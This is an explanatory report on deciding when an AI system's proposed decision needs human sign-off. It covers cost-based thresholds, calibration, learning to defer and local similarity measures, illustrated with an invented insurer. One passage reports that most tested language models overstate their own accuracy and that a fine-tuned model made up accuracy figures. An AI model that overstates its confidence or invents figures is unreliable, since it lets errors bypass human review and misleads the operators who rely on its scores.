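# Using local uncertainty and complexity to decide when an AI decision needs human sign-off

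## What a sign-off threshold decides

Many organisations let software propose decisions on individual cases, such as whether to grant a loan, pay an insurance claim, renew a prescription or run a command on a server. The software computes a number, the score, for each proposed action, and a rule compares the score with a fixed value, the sign-off threshold. Actions on one side of the threshold run at once, while those on the other wait for an operator, a person who can approve, change or refuse them. The operator's approval of an action is a sign-off.

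Researchers studied classifiers that could decline to answer as early as 1970 (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*). Under Chow's rule, the classic version, a classifier gives its most probable answer only when that answer's probability is high enough. Papers call withholding an answer rejecting, abstaining, deferring or escalating, and all of these can mean referring the case to a person. The stakes have grown since 1970 because an accepted answer may now be a payment or a prescription. Utah, for example, is piloting an AI agent that processes prescription renewals for 192 drugs (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *The Clinician's Veto*).

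### One claim, start to finish

Suppose an insurer decides 10,000 home claims a month (all figures in this example are invented). Each review costs £20 in operator time. A wrong decision costs £400, whether the insurer should have paid the claim or refused it.

An insurer receives a claim for a burst pipe. Its software reads the form, the photographs and the policy, and suggests paying £1,800. It also computes a score, which in the simplest design is the model's own stated probability that the suggestion is right. The score is 0.93, below the insurer's threshold of 0.95, so the payment is held and the claim joins an operator's queue. The operator sees the suggestion, the score and an explanation, which might include the relevant policy clause and three similar past claims. If the score had been 0.96, the insurer would have paid the £1,800 without human review.

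*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement on clinical audits. An agent searches a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, then cites its evidence and states its confidence as a percentage. The rule then accepts the finished audit or sends it to a clinician. Because the agent finishes its work before the rule is applied, the researchers could save each run and replay it under any threshold. They could not have done this if operators had stepped in partway and changed what the agent did next. Across 750 cases, one model used only five distinct confidence values and another used 36. A threshold cannot separate two cases with the same score, so the first model's cases could be divided in very few ways.

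Sign-off also comes in stronger and weaker forms. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) distinguish set-ups where the person can only let the machine proceed or stop it, set-ups where the person's answer becomes the output, and set-ups where person and machine go back and forth continuously. Their example is a route planner, which can show the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work out the journey with the driver from the beginning. An insurer whose operators can only press "pay" or "do not pay" has the weakest form, even if it advertises that a human reviews every doubtful claim.

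### Coverage, selective risk and calibration

Coverage and selective risk describe what a threshold does. Coverage is the share of cases the system decides without an operator, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes selective risk as the risk of a "silent" failure. If the insurer's model is right on 95% of claims overall, letting it decide every claim gives 100% coverage and a selective risk of 5%.

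| Threshold | Claims decided without an operator | Coverage | Wrong decisions among them | Selective risk | Claims referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 100% | 500 | 5.0% | 0 |
| 0.80 | 9,500 | 95% | 335 | 3.5% | 500 |
| 0.90 | 8,500 | 85% | 185 | 2.2% | 1,500 |
| 0.95 | 7,000 | 70% | 80 | 1.1% | 3,000 |
| 0.99 | 4,000 | 40% | 20 | 0.5% | 6,000 |

Each step down the table lowers both coverage and selective risk, but the lower risk may not justify the extra reviews. Moving from 0.95 to 0.99 prevents at most 60 more errors, which would have cost £24,000, and adds 3,000 reviews, which cost £60,000. The ratio of the cost of an error to the cost of a review determines where to stop. Staffing may set a lower limit. If the operators' review budget, the number of cases they can examine, is 1,500 claims a month, the insurer cannot go above 0.90.

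Raising the threshold can only lower coverage. It lowers selective risk only if the wrong decisions tend to have low scores. If the scores were random numbers, about 5% of the automated claims would be wrong at every threshold, and the insurer would be paying to review claims chosen at random. Overall accuracy does not show how well the scores pick out wrong decisions. In the clinical audits of Chatrath and colleagues, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To meet the same 76% target for agent and clinicians together, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%. On the insurer's claims, a gap of that size would mean 960 more reviews a month, at a cost of £19,200.

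That target belongs to the whole arrangement, operators included, and the formula behind it is simple:

reliability = coverage × accuracy on automated cases + (1 − coverage) × operators' accuracy on referred cases

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, rather than having clinicians review the referred audits. Under the same assumption, the share of correct decisions in the insurer's table rises from 95% to 96.7% at a threshold of 0.90, but drops to 93.8% at 0.99. That is worse than having no operators, because the insurer now refers thousands of claims that the model would have decided almost perfectly to people who get one in ten wrong. The 90% figure is also a simplification, because the threshold is designed to select unusual cases, and operators may do worse on those than on ordinary ones.

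A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that nine in ten of the cases it scores at 90% are right. The insurer's model meets this standard. It made 60 errors on the 3,000 claims it scored between 0.95 and 0.99, so it was right on 98% of them. If it had given the same scores but been right on only 87% of those claims, 390 payments or refusals would have been wrong, and the rule would still have let them through without sign-off. A badly calibrated score can still rank cases usefully, but the insurer could no longer treat 0.95 as a probability and weigh it against £20 and £400.

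*Act or Escalate?* (2026) compared eight language models on four datasets and found that most overestimated their own accuracy. It also let the models decide when to refer a case. Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5-mini tended to act once their accuracy passed roughly 54%, while GPT-5-nano and three others tended to refer cases until it was above 91%. A firm that leaves the choice to the model is therefore using a threshold that it did not set and will not know until it measures it.

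### Two kinds of uncertainty

A low score can have different causes, and the cause affects whether a review is worth £20. Suppose one claim concerns a fire that began in an electric scooter's battery, and the training data hold only nine such claims. The model's uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of examples, and a few hundred more would probably resolve it. Now suppose a fence has come down in a storm. Of past claims with the same details on the form, half turned out to be storm damage and half rot, and the form does not record which. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that more forms like these would confirm the even split without settling the claim. The literature on rejection makes much the same distinction. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), for example, separates novelty rejection, for regions with little or no training data, from ambiguity rejection,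 for regions where the right label is unclear.

The usual argument for sign-off follows from this distinction. An operator may know about scooter batteries, or can reason from the exclusions in the policy, and the decision gives the model a tenth example. With the fence, an operator who reads the same form has the same even odds of being right as the model, so the insurer spends £20 without making the claim any less likely to go wrong.

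But the argument assumes that the operator has only the form, and an operator can telephone for more information. Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a given set of inputs, and measuring something further can reduce it, as *JUCAL* (2026) points out. Here, a neighbour's photograph of the fence from last summer would be enough. There is good evidence that experts have information beyond an algorithm's inputs. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, looked for groups of patients whose chest X-rays no algorithm in a chosen class could usefully tell apart, then checked whether physicians' judgements still tracked the diagnosis within each group. The algorithms often did better than the physicians on average, but in one X-ray task human judgement improved the predictions for an identifiable subset of nearly 30% of patients. *Auditing for Human Expertise*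 (2023) reports that emergency department doctors deciding whether to admit patients with gastrointestinal bleeding appeared to use information that a standard screening tool did not have.

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual advice, recommending that ambiguous cases go to people and that epistemic uncertainty be handled by collecting more data. Much of the difference comes from its tasks, which involve judging the sentiment, emotion and toxicity of texts. Competent readers disagree about these, and the correct label is itself a human judgement. The advice also suits whoever is improving the model over the coming months, whereas the scooter claim needs an answer this week. A better test for a referral is probably whether the operator has information, or authority to make a judgement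 call, that the model lacks, and the type of uncertainty is only a clue to that.

Prescribers want to see different things in the two situations. LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 of them in the United States, mostly from one university-associated hospital system. For a case with several defensible treatments, 71.0% wanted the system to list the competing options and 15.3% wanted no recommendation. For a case unlike the system's training data, 36.9% wanted the list and 46.9% wanted no recommendation.

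The definitions are less clear-cut than the scooter and fence examples suggest. *Position* (2025), which deals with uncertainty in language-model agents, describes one school that calls any error remaining within the chosen type of model aleatoric, and another that rejects the label if a richer model could remove the error. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, challenges the phrase "more data". His proof uses a toy world with two kinds of case. All the training data come from the first kind, where outcomes are fair coin flips. A single hidden fact determines every outcome of the second kind. First-kind data reveal nothing about that fact, so no amount of them reduces the uncertainty about a second-kind case, but one observation of the second kind removes it entirely. For the insurer, this means that another year of house claims may not improve its model's predictions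 about houseboats, while a single houseboat claim that an operator has properly investigated could improve them a lot.

### Accuracy near the case

The insurer's figure of 95% is an average over all claims and may not hold for claims like the one on the screen. Suppose 100 of the 7,000 claims that pass the 0.95 threshold concern holiday lets, and the model gets 40 of those wrong. The table would still show 80 errors and a selective risk of 1.1%, and the scores would still look well calibrated across the band. But a landlord whose holiday-let claim passes the threshold would face a 40% chance of a wrong decision that no operator will see. A local measure tries to catch this by computing the score from the cases most similar to the current one or from the model's behaviour close to it.

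Gaps of this size occur in real systems. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to detect enlarged hearts on chest X-rays and tested it on 22,281 images, where it was 87% accurate. When they split the results by recorded attributes such as sex, age, race and camera angle, no group fell below 80%. A clustering algorithm then formed 15 groups from the images' features and the model's predictions, and accuracy in the worst group was 61%. The model had labelled nearly every image in that group as diseased, including 98% of the healthy ones. Part of the drop reflects how common the disease was in that group. But prevalence does not explain why the chance that the model ranked a diseased image above a healthy one also fell, from 86% overall to 67%.

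*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same team, found a group of 738 skin-lesion images on which a cancer classifier was right 5% of the time. All but 17 of the lesions were benign, so the classifier must have called almost every benign one malignant. Neither study used its groups to refer cases. They show that software can find groups with high error rates after the fact, but not whether a local score can flag a new case from such a group in time.

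### Where the views part

There are four main views on when an AI should refer a case to a person. The first is to use the AI's confidence to estimate the expected loss from acting, and refer the case if that loss exceeds the cost of a review. In a survey by LaRocco and colleagues, 67.4% of clinicians would not permit AI prescribing without a version of this rule, a calibrated confidence gate.

The second view relies on the cases near the one being decided. *Explainable and automated decisions in computer-based reasoning systems* (Hazard, Fusting and Resnick, 2022), a patent from the company Diveplane, describes a system of this type. The system takes its suggested action from stored cases that match the new one, and bases its certainty score on conviction, a measure of how surprising a case is given the others.

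The third view is that the consequences of the action, or the law, should decide whether a human signs off, however confident the model is. The same clinicians also lean this way. Nearly a quarter would let an AI renew a low-risk drug for an uncomplicated patient without sign-off, but no more than about 5% would let it start any new prescription that way. The fourth view is that organisations should stop relying on case-by-case sign-off as a safeguard. Chiodo and colleagues do not go quite that far, but they warn that a human in the loop can end up protecting a faulty system by taking the blame for it, so that the system stays in use.

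These views differ on four questions, all of which evidence can address. Do the scores identify the decisions that are wrong? If not, the first two views lose their basis, and a rule based on consequence begins to look better. Can a threshold guarantee an error rate, or does it only describe past cases? How well do operators judge the cases they receive, given that even a 90% success rate can leave the insurer worse off than no review? What happened to errors and workloads where organisations used such thresholds?

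## Setting the threshold from confidence and costs

The most direct way to set a threshold is to compare the £20 the insurer spends on reviewing a claim with the expected cost of acting without review, which is £400 times the chance that the model is wrong about that claim. If that chance is 3%, acting costs £12 on average, so a review would waste money. If it is 10%, acting costs £40 on average, so a review saves money, provided the operator gets the claim right.

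*Act or Escalate?* proves that exactly one threshold minimises expected cost when the probabilities are accurate and every review costs the same. A firm that sets the threshold lower pays for errors that a cheap review would have caught, while one that sets it higher pays people to confirm decisions that were almost certainly right.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked this out in 1957 for machines that read characters printed on cheques. Agrawala (1977), in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, reprinted the paper with Chow's 1970 sequel. A smudged 4 can look like a 9, so Chow let the machine reject a character instead of naming it. He assigned a loss to every outcome, highest for misreadings, lower for rejections and lowest for correct readings. The losses could also differ between misreadings, because mistaking a 4 for an asterisk may do less harm than mistaking it for a 9. The machine then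 chose the option with the lowest expected loss.

The 1970 paper deals with the simpler case in which all errors cost the same and so do all rejections. The machine then needs only the probability of the most likely character, and it rejects when that probability is below 1 − t, where

t = (cost of a rejection − cost of a correct reading) ÷ (cost of an error − cost of a correct reading)

For the insurer, t is 20 ÷ 400, or 0.05, which gives the 0.95 threshold it already uses. Chow expected rejected characters to go to a rescan or a manual inspection. Giving that step a fixed cost amounts to assuming that the inspector is equally reliable on every character.

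Chow also showed how much error an extra rejection prevents at the threshold. Among claims scored just below 0.95, about 5% would go wrong without a review. Reviewing 100 of them costs £2,000 and prevents about five errors, which would also have cost £2,000. Reviewing a claim with a lower score saves more than it costs on average, and reviewing one with a higher score saves less.

Human review can also be too expensive to use at all. If the only possible answers are "pay" and "refuse", the likelier one has a probability of at least 0.5, so the expected cost of choosing it is at most half the cost of an error. An insurer whose reviews cost more than half as much as its errors should therefore never refer a claim.

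### Acting, asking or doing nothing

When an action is optional, the system can also do nothing. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that helped people arrange meetings. It analysed each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to see a calendar or make an appointment. Its classifier had been trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut could then open the calendar and fill in the appointment, ask whether the user wanted this, or do nothing.

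Horvitz gave each option one value for when the user wants help and another for when the user does not, then weighted the two by their probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that an unwanted calendar window wastes 20 seconds, a question always takes 4 seconds, and a user who wanted help but got none spends 16 seconds on the job. If p is the probability that the user wants help, the expected costs in seconds are:

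- doing nothing: 16p
- asking: 4
- acting: 20(1 − p)

The rule has two thresholds, because the cheapest option is to do nothing when p is below 0.25, ask when it is between 0.25 and 0.80, and act when it is above 0.80. An insurer doesn't need the lower threshold, because every claimant needs an answer. An agent that proposes deleting old files from a server does need it, to keep low-confidence proposals out of the operators' queue.

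The thresholds depend on the situation. If the user is concentrating on something else and an unwanted window now wastes 40 seconds, the upper threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.90. A user in a hurry loses more when LookOut does nothing, so the threshold for offering help falls. LookOut could also do only part of a task when it was unsure. If it could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user. A patent that Horvitz filed for Microsoft in the same year includes both automatic action and a suggested action that waits for the user's approval, which is what this report means by sign-off.

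LookOut's users could enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz pointed out that a threshold set by hand still implies values for the outcomes. If a review costs £20 and operators make no mistakes, an insurer that picks 0.99 because it sounds safe is acting as if each error cost £2,000.

### Allowing for operators' mistakes

Operators make mistakes too, and the rule has to include them. Let p be the probability that the model's suggestion is right, q the probability that the decision is wrong after a review, R the cost of a review and E the cost of an error. Then:

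- acting costs (1 − p)E on average
- referring costs R + qE on average
- acting is cheaper when (1 − p)E < R + qE
- dividing by E and rearranging gives p > 1 − q − R/E

With a perfect operator, q is 0 and the insurer should act without review when confidence is above 1 − 0 − 0.05 = 0.95. With an operator who errs 5% of the time, the threshold falls to 0.90. Each review then costs £20 in wages and another £20 in expected mistakes, so it has to prevent twice as much expected loss to be worth doing.

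Applied to the insurer's 10,000 monthly claims, the same arithmetic gives these totals for errors and reviews together:

| Threshold | Operators never wrong | Operators wrong on 5% | Operators wrong on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £200,000 | £200,000 | £200,000 |
| 0.80 | £144,000 | £154,000 | £164,000 |
| 0.90 | £104,000 | £134,000 | £164,000 |
| 0.95 | £92,000 | £152,000 | £212,000 |
| 0.99 | £128,000 | £248,000 | £368,000 |

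The row with the lowest total cost moves up the table as the operators get worse. In the last column, thresholds of 0.80 and 0.90 have the same total cost because the formula puts the best threshold between them, at 0.85. A threshold of 0.99 in that column costs nearly twice as much as having no operators.

The same formula also works when costs differ from claim to claim. If an error on a large claim would cost £10,000, the threshold with a perfect operator is 0.998. Costs can also depend on the type of error. Suppose a wrong payment costs £200 and a wrong refusal £1,000, because refused claimants complain and sometimes sue. The insurer should then pay automatically when the probability that the claim is valid is above 0.90, refuse automatically when it is below 0.02, and refer everything in between. This partly answers the argument for basing sign-off on consequences, because more serious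 consequences raise E and therefore the threshold.

The formula minimises average cost, but a firm that one bad decision could bankrupt cares about more than the average. Chatrath and colleagues' framework searches for the cheapest oversight policy that meets a reliability target, and it can add a limit on the worst losses where the severity of failures matters. The formula also requires someone to put a price on an error, which is easier for an overpaid claim than for a wrong prescription.

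### When the stated confidence is wrong

The insurer never observes p, only the model's stated confidence, which may be too high or too low. According to *Act or Escalate?*, a constant bias moves the effective threshold by the same amount in the opposite direction. If the model overstates its chances by four percentage points, a threshold of 0.95 lets through claims on which it is right only 91% of the time. Acting on those claims costs £36 on average, against £20 for a review by a perfect operator.

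A constant bias is easy to correct once someone has measured it. Here the insurer would raise the threshold to 0.99. A bias that varies with the kind of case is harder to correct. Across tasks, one language model's estimates of its own accuracy ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports better results on satellite-type images that combine several sensors. An insurer whose model is four points overconfident about fires and three points underconfident about leaks would use 0.99 for fires and 0.92 for leaks.

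Chow's 1970 paper showed that, if a model's probabilities are right, its error rate can be calculated from its scores alone. The insurer could then average the model's stated chances of error over the claims it automates, without checking how any of them turned out. Keinosuke Fukunaga and David Kessell tested this method in a 1972 paper and found that it underestimated the error rate when they estimated the model's parameters from a limited sample. They suggested using at least ten training examples per class for every measured feature to bring the decision rule reasonably close to the best possible performance.

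A firm could state the costs in a prompt and let a language model apply the rule. *Act or Escalate?* tested this with errors that cost four times as much as a referral, so the right threshold was 75%. Each case came with a sentence giving the accuracy of a simple prediction rule on similar cases, and the researchers counted how often the model acted or referred correctly. Qwen3.5-9B was correct 62.0% of the time without the cost information, 63.9% with it, and 78.8% with extended reasoning as well. GPT-5-mini rose from 64.7% to 75.8% with the cost information, and to 87.1% with more reasoning as well.

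Fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and it then made the right choice almost every time, even on a film-recommendation task left out of the training. But when they removed the sentence about accuracy, it chose correctly only about 84% of the time, because it made up accuracy figures. The difficult part is getting the probability. Ordinary code can then compare it with 0.75 perfectly, so there is little reason to give that step to a language model.

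### When operators' time is fixed

Many organisations have a fixed review budget, at least in the short term, so they cannot buy another review for £20. Chow covered this case in 1957 with an alternative criterion, which minimises the error rate for a given rejection rate. The solution is again a cut-off on the probability of the best answer, but it is now set by the permitted number of rejections, and the costs no longer affect it.

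In practice, the insurer sorts its claims by score and sends the lowest ones to operators until their time runs out. If operators can review 1,500 claims, the cut-off is 0.90. This method depends much less on the accuracy of the model's probabilities, because it uses only their order. If the model overstated every probability by four points, operators would still see the same 1,500 claims.

This method is convenient, but its threshold moves with the volume of work. If a storm doubles the number of claims and the mix of scores stays the same, 1,500 reviews cover only 7.5% of them and the cut-off drops to somewhere between 0.80 and 0.90. An operator would review a claim scored at 0.88 in an ordinary month but might not after the storm. Claims also arrive one at a time, so the insurer cannot wait until the end of the month to sort them. It has to estimate the cut-off from recent weeks, so operators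 will sometimes have more claims than they can review and sometimes have none.

Costs affect the review order again when some errors are more expensive than others. Suppose one claim has a score of 0.80 and an error would cost £400, while another has a score of 0.97 and an error would cost £6,000. If operators make no mistakes, reviewing the first saves £80 on average and reviewing the second saves £180. Operators should review the second claim first, even though the model is more confident about it. If some reviews take longer than others, the insurer should rank claims by the average saving per minute of operator time.

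The insurer can also use costs to check whether its review budget is the right size. Increasing the budget from 1,500 to 3,000 reviews would save it £12,000 a month if its operators never made mistakes, but would lose it £18,000 a month if they were wrong on 5% of claims. It therefore needs to know how often its operators make mistakes before hiring more.

### Operators who are better at some cases than others

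The main objection to Chow's rule is that q, which we have so far treated as a single number, varies from case to case. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) imagine a model that looks for melanoma and does badly on the rare kind that lacks pigment. A rule based on confidence would send those patients to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting that kind, the patients would be better off with the uncertain model.

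Two claims show how this affects the insurer. In the first, for cracks in a wall, the model's suggestion has an 88% chance of being right, and operators, who have to judge from photographs whether the ground has moved, get 30% of such claims wrong. In the second, for a stolen bicycle, the model's suggestion has a 93% chance of being right, and an operator who phones the shop to check the serial number is wrong 0.1% of the time.

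| Claim | p | q | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of referring | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked wall | 0.88 | 0.30 | £48.00 | £140.00 | Act |
| Stolen bicycle | 0.93 | 0.001 | £28.00 | £20.40 | Refer |

A threshold of 0.90, which suits operators who err on 5% of claims overall, gives the wrong result for both claims. It sends the wall claim, which scored 0.88, to operators who will probably make matters worse, and it pays the bicycle claim, which scored 0.93, without the telephone call. No single threshold gets both right, because it would have to let through the lower score and stop the higher one. The formula still works if each claim has its own q, which gives thresholds of 0.65 for the wall and 0.949 for the bicycle.

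Chow's rule is therefore a special case of a more general method, which Madras and colleagues call learning to defer because the system learns from data which cases to hand over. They prove that if the reviewer's expected loss is the same on every case, their method has the same objective as ordinary rejection. The constant loss adds to the fixed charge for each referral, just as the insurer's £20 for mistakes was added to the £20 for wages.

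The researchers tested it by predicting whether defendants would reoffend. To simulate the human decision-makers, they trained a second neural network with information the first one lacked, then reversed 30% of its decisions on defendants below the average age. This made the simulated reviewer less accurate overall than the model, but the best combination of the two still beat either one alone. At every referral rate, the system that had learned to defer was more accurate than one that deferred based on the model's own confidence, because it referred more of the older defendants and fewer of the younger ones.

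The test was favourable because the reviewer's weakness followed a clear line based on the defendant's age, which was one of the model's inputs. Operators who make mistakes when they are tired or when the photographs are poor would be harder to predict.

### Training the model and the referral rule together

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows how to train the model and the referral rule together. When the aim is to make the fewest errors, the best system refers a case if the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. If referring has a constant cost instead, this becomes Chow's rule. Neither probability is known, so the system has to learn both from past cases.

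Training cannot minimise the number of errors directly. Neural networks learn through small adjustments to their parameters, each in the direction that reduces a loss. A small adjustment usually changes no decisions, so the number of errors stays the same and then jumps, leaving no slope for training to follow. Researchers therefore use a surrogate loss, a smooth quantity that stands in for the error count. A good surrogate is consistent: given unlimited data and a completely flexible model, the system that minimises it also makes the best decisions.

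Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate requires only one change to an ordinary classifier. Besides an output for each possible answer, the network has an extra output for "refer". The outputs are shares that add up to 1, and the system takes the option with the largest share. For each training case the loss is

−log(share of the right answer) − log(share of "refer"), with the second term included only if the expert was right

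When the expert was right, training raises the shares of both the right answer and "refer". When the expert was wrong, it raises only the share of the right answer and lowers that of "refer". After enough cases, the shares settle in proportion to the probabilities of the answers and the probability that the expert is right. For the cracked wall, if the model favours paying, the shares would be 0.52 for "pay", 0.07 for "refuse" and 0.41 for "refer", so the insurer pays. For the bicycle, "refer" has the largest share, at 0.50, compared with 0.47 for the likeliest answer.

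This version treats reviews as free. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) allows for a referral cost with two parts, one that applies only when the expert is wrong (the insurer's £400) and one that applies to every referral (the insurer's £20).

A firm could instead train one model to decide claims and another to predict the operators' accuracy, then compare them. Mozannar and Sontag argue that this wastes a limited model's capacity, because a simple model trained to fit every case may fit none of them well. A model trained together with the referral rule can use its capacity on the cases that the expert doesn't handle. In 200 simulated trials of this situation, their joint training method was 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average than two separately trained models. On a standard set of small photographs with a simulated expert,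 the average advantage was one point, but with only 2,000 training images it was nearly eight.

The gain can cost more than it is worth. In another experiment, Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert from the recorded answers of real people, who were right on 91.0% of cat pictures and 97.8% of horses. Joint training gave the system and expert a combined accuracy of 96.3%, against 95.1% for the separate models. But the jointly trained system decided only 52% of the images itself, while the separate models decided 79%. At the insurer's prices, 10,000 such cases would cost about £245,000 with joint training and £237,000 with separate models, because the extra reviews cost more than the errors they prevent. This shows that a firm should include the price of a review before training and should not judge the result by accuracy alone, though it is not a fair test of joint training, since the experiment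 put no price on a review.

Neither comparing confidence nor joint training makes the outcome fair. A rule that gives every error the same cost ignores who bears the errors. Mozannar and Sontag trained a classifier to find hateful and offensive tweets. Its false-alarm rate was 0.226 higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. Their simulated expert was equally accurate on both groups, and its gap was only 0.03. But when they combined the classifier and expert by comparing confidence, the gap grew to 0.449, about twice that of the classifier alone. Joint training did not significantly reduce the gap.

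### The data it takes

Learning to defer requires past cases that record the model's input, the operator's decision and the correct decision. A firm that already uses a threshold has operator decisions only for the cases it referred. The insurer doesn't know how well its operators would do on claims scored above 0.95, because they never see any. To find out, it would have to send them a random sample of those claims and pay for reviews that the threshold doesn't require.

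The sample doesn't have to be enormous, because the insurer only needs to know whether q is above or below a cutoff. Referring the bicycle claim is worthwhile if operators err on fewer than 2% of such claims, and about 150 reviewed claims without a mistake would be good evidence of that. At £20 each, those reviews would cost £3,000, plus the cost of establishing the right answers. For the cracked wall, the cutoff is 7%, and six mistakes in 20 reviews would be enough to show that referral isn't worthwhile.

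When there are few such records, Mozannar and Sontag first train a small model to predict when the expert errs, then use its predictions to fill in the expert's results on the remaining cases. In the experiment with cat and horse pictures, they had human answers for 5,000 images and filled in the other 50,000. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, arguing that people tend to make similar mistakes. Pooling would help an insurer with 40 operators who each review a few cracked walls a year, but it would hide the greater skill of an operator who used to be a surveyor.

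Joint training is also impossible for a firm that buys its model from a supplier and cannot retrain it. The firm can still estimate q separately for each type of claim and put it into the formula, which would fix both of the insurer's mistakes. On the tweets, with an expert who was weaker on one group, comparing separately trained estimates gave 92.4% accuracy, joint training gave 92.9%, and a rule that used the expert's true error rates gave 93.2%. When the pattern in the operators' mistakes is that plain, most of the benefit probably comes from measuring it, whichever method is used.

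### Several experts, and information at a price

Recent work has found weaknesses in the surrogate losses. Consistency assumes a completely flexible model, but real models are limited. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that earlier surrogates lack a further property, realizable consistency. A surrogate has this property if minimising it finds an error-free combination of model and referral rule whenever the chosen type of model contains one. The paper also covers referral to several experts whose costs depend on the case. The insurer would then choose between a claims handler at £20 and, say, a surveyor at £90, instead of sending every referral to one queue.

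*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) adds a second choice, what information to buy for the expert. Suppose a £15 ground report would cut the operators' errors on cracked walls from 30% to 2%. Referring the claim with the report would cost £20 for the review, £15 for the report and £8 in expected errors, or £43 in all. That is less than the £48 it costs to let the model act, so the claim should now go to an operator. If the same report cut the model's error rate only from 12% to 10%, letting the model act with it would cost £55, so the report is worth buying only for the operator.

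Montreuil and colleagues prove that a system trained by multiplying one loss for choosing the expert by another for choosing the information can pick the wrong expert. In their example, the first expert has a cost of 0.10 unaided and 0.90 with a piece of expensive information, while the second has a cost of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert unaided, but a system trained on the multiplied loss chooses the second, because the expensive option counts against the first expert even though nobody would use it.

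Their own method can learn from records that contain all or only part of the paid information. It uses one unaided expert as a reference, because every record shows whether that expert was right. It then estimates how often each combination of expert and information fails when the reference expert is right, and how often it fails when the reference expert is wrong. If those rates are 10% and 60%, and the reference expert is wrong on 20% of cases, the combination fails on 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20% of cases. On two datasets, one of them for checking factual claims, the method had the lowest average loss at every price tested when the training records were complete.

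All these methods learn about particular experts, and staff change. If an insurer measured its operators' errors on cracked walls last year and has since replaced half the team, or trained them all in ground movement, its q is out of date. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses referral to a changing group of experts. Until such methods are in common use, the insurer has to keep sending its operators a few claims they would not otherwise see and counting their mistakes.

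## Measuring uncertainty and complexity around a single case

The cost rule uses p, the probability that the model's suggestion is right, but a model's stated confidence can be accurate on average and still far too high for one kind of claim, such as the holiday lets. An insurer that keeps records can also estimate p by finding the past claims most like the new one and counting how often the model got them wrong. If the model was wrong on 8 of the 20 most similar claims, the estimate of p for the new one is 0.60, and an operator should see it even if the model's stated confidence is 0.97.

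This check needs no access to the model's inner workings, so it suits a firm that buys its model from a supplier. It also gives the operator 20 real claims to look at, but that is a small sample. Suppose the model is right on 97% of burst pipes and 93% of roof leaks, so that under a 0.95 threshold the burst-pipe claims should be automated and the roof-leak claims should wait for human sign-off. Twenty similar past claims will include no errors 54% of the time for a burst pipe and 23% of the time for a roof leak, so a clean record is only weak evidence that a claim is safe to automate. Local evidence is much better at exposing a large failure, like the one on holiday lets, than at deciding cases near the threshold.

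### A system built on similar cases

*Explainable and automated decisions in computer-based reasoning systems*, a patent Diveplane (now Howso) filed in 2018, describes a system whose model is the stored cases themselves. Each case pairs a context (the facts known at the time) with the action someone took.

When a request arrives, the system finds the stored cases closest to it and combines their actions into one suggestion, for example by a vote or an average. It then computes one or more measures of this neighbourhood and compares them with thresholds. If the measures pass, the system carries out the action; otherwise, it sends the suggestion and the measures to an operator. The patent's examples include cars, loans and voice assistants. If someone asks a voice assistant to unlock the door while the family's calendar shows they are away, the system could ask for confirmation by phone, because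 the voice might be a recording.

When a model is made of stored cases, a firm can trace every decision to particular cases. Such a model need not be less accurate than other models. *A Theory of the Mechanics of Information* (Hazard, Resnick and colleagues, 2025) compares Howso's software with XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. Across 145 classification datasets, both were right about 83% of the time when the researchers tuned Howso's software to predict one particular feature. Without that tuning, Howso's software was right 81% of the time.

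The patent's main measures, and the side of the threshold on which the action runs, are:

| Measure | What the system computes | Action runs when the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Action probability | Share of similar cases that have the suggested action | High |
| Distance to a different action | Distance to the nearest case with another action | High |
| Features out of range | How many features fall outside the range among similar cases, or by how much | Low |
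| Feature residuals | Typical error in predicting each feature from similar cases | Low |
| Regional model complexity | Disorder among similar cases | Low |
| Fractal dimension | Number of small boxes it takes to cover the similar cases | Low |
| Conviction | Expected surprise divided by observed surprise | High |

### Counting votes

In the patent's example, five of nine similar cases have action A, three have B and one has C. For the insurer, these actions could be paying in full, paying in part and refusing to pay. The action probability of A is 5 ÷ 9, or 55.6%.

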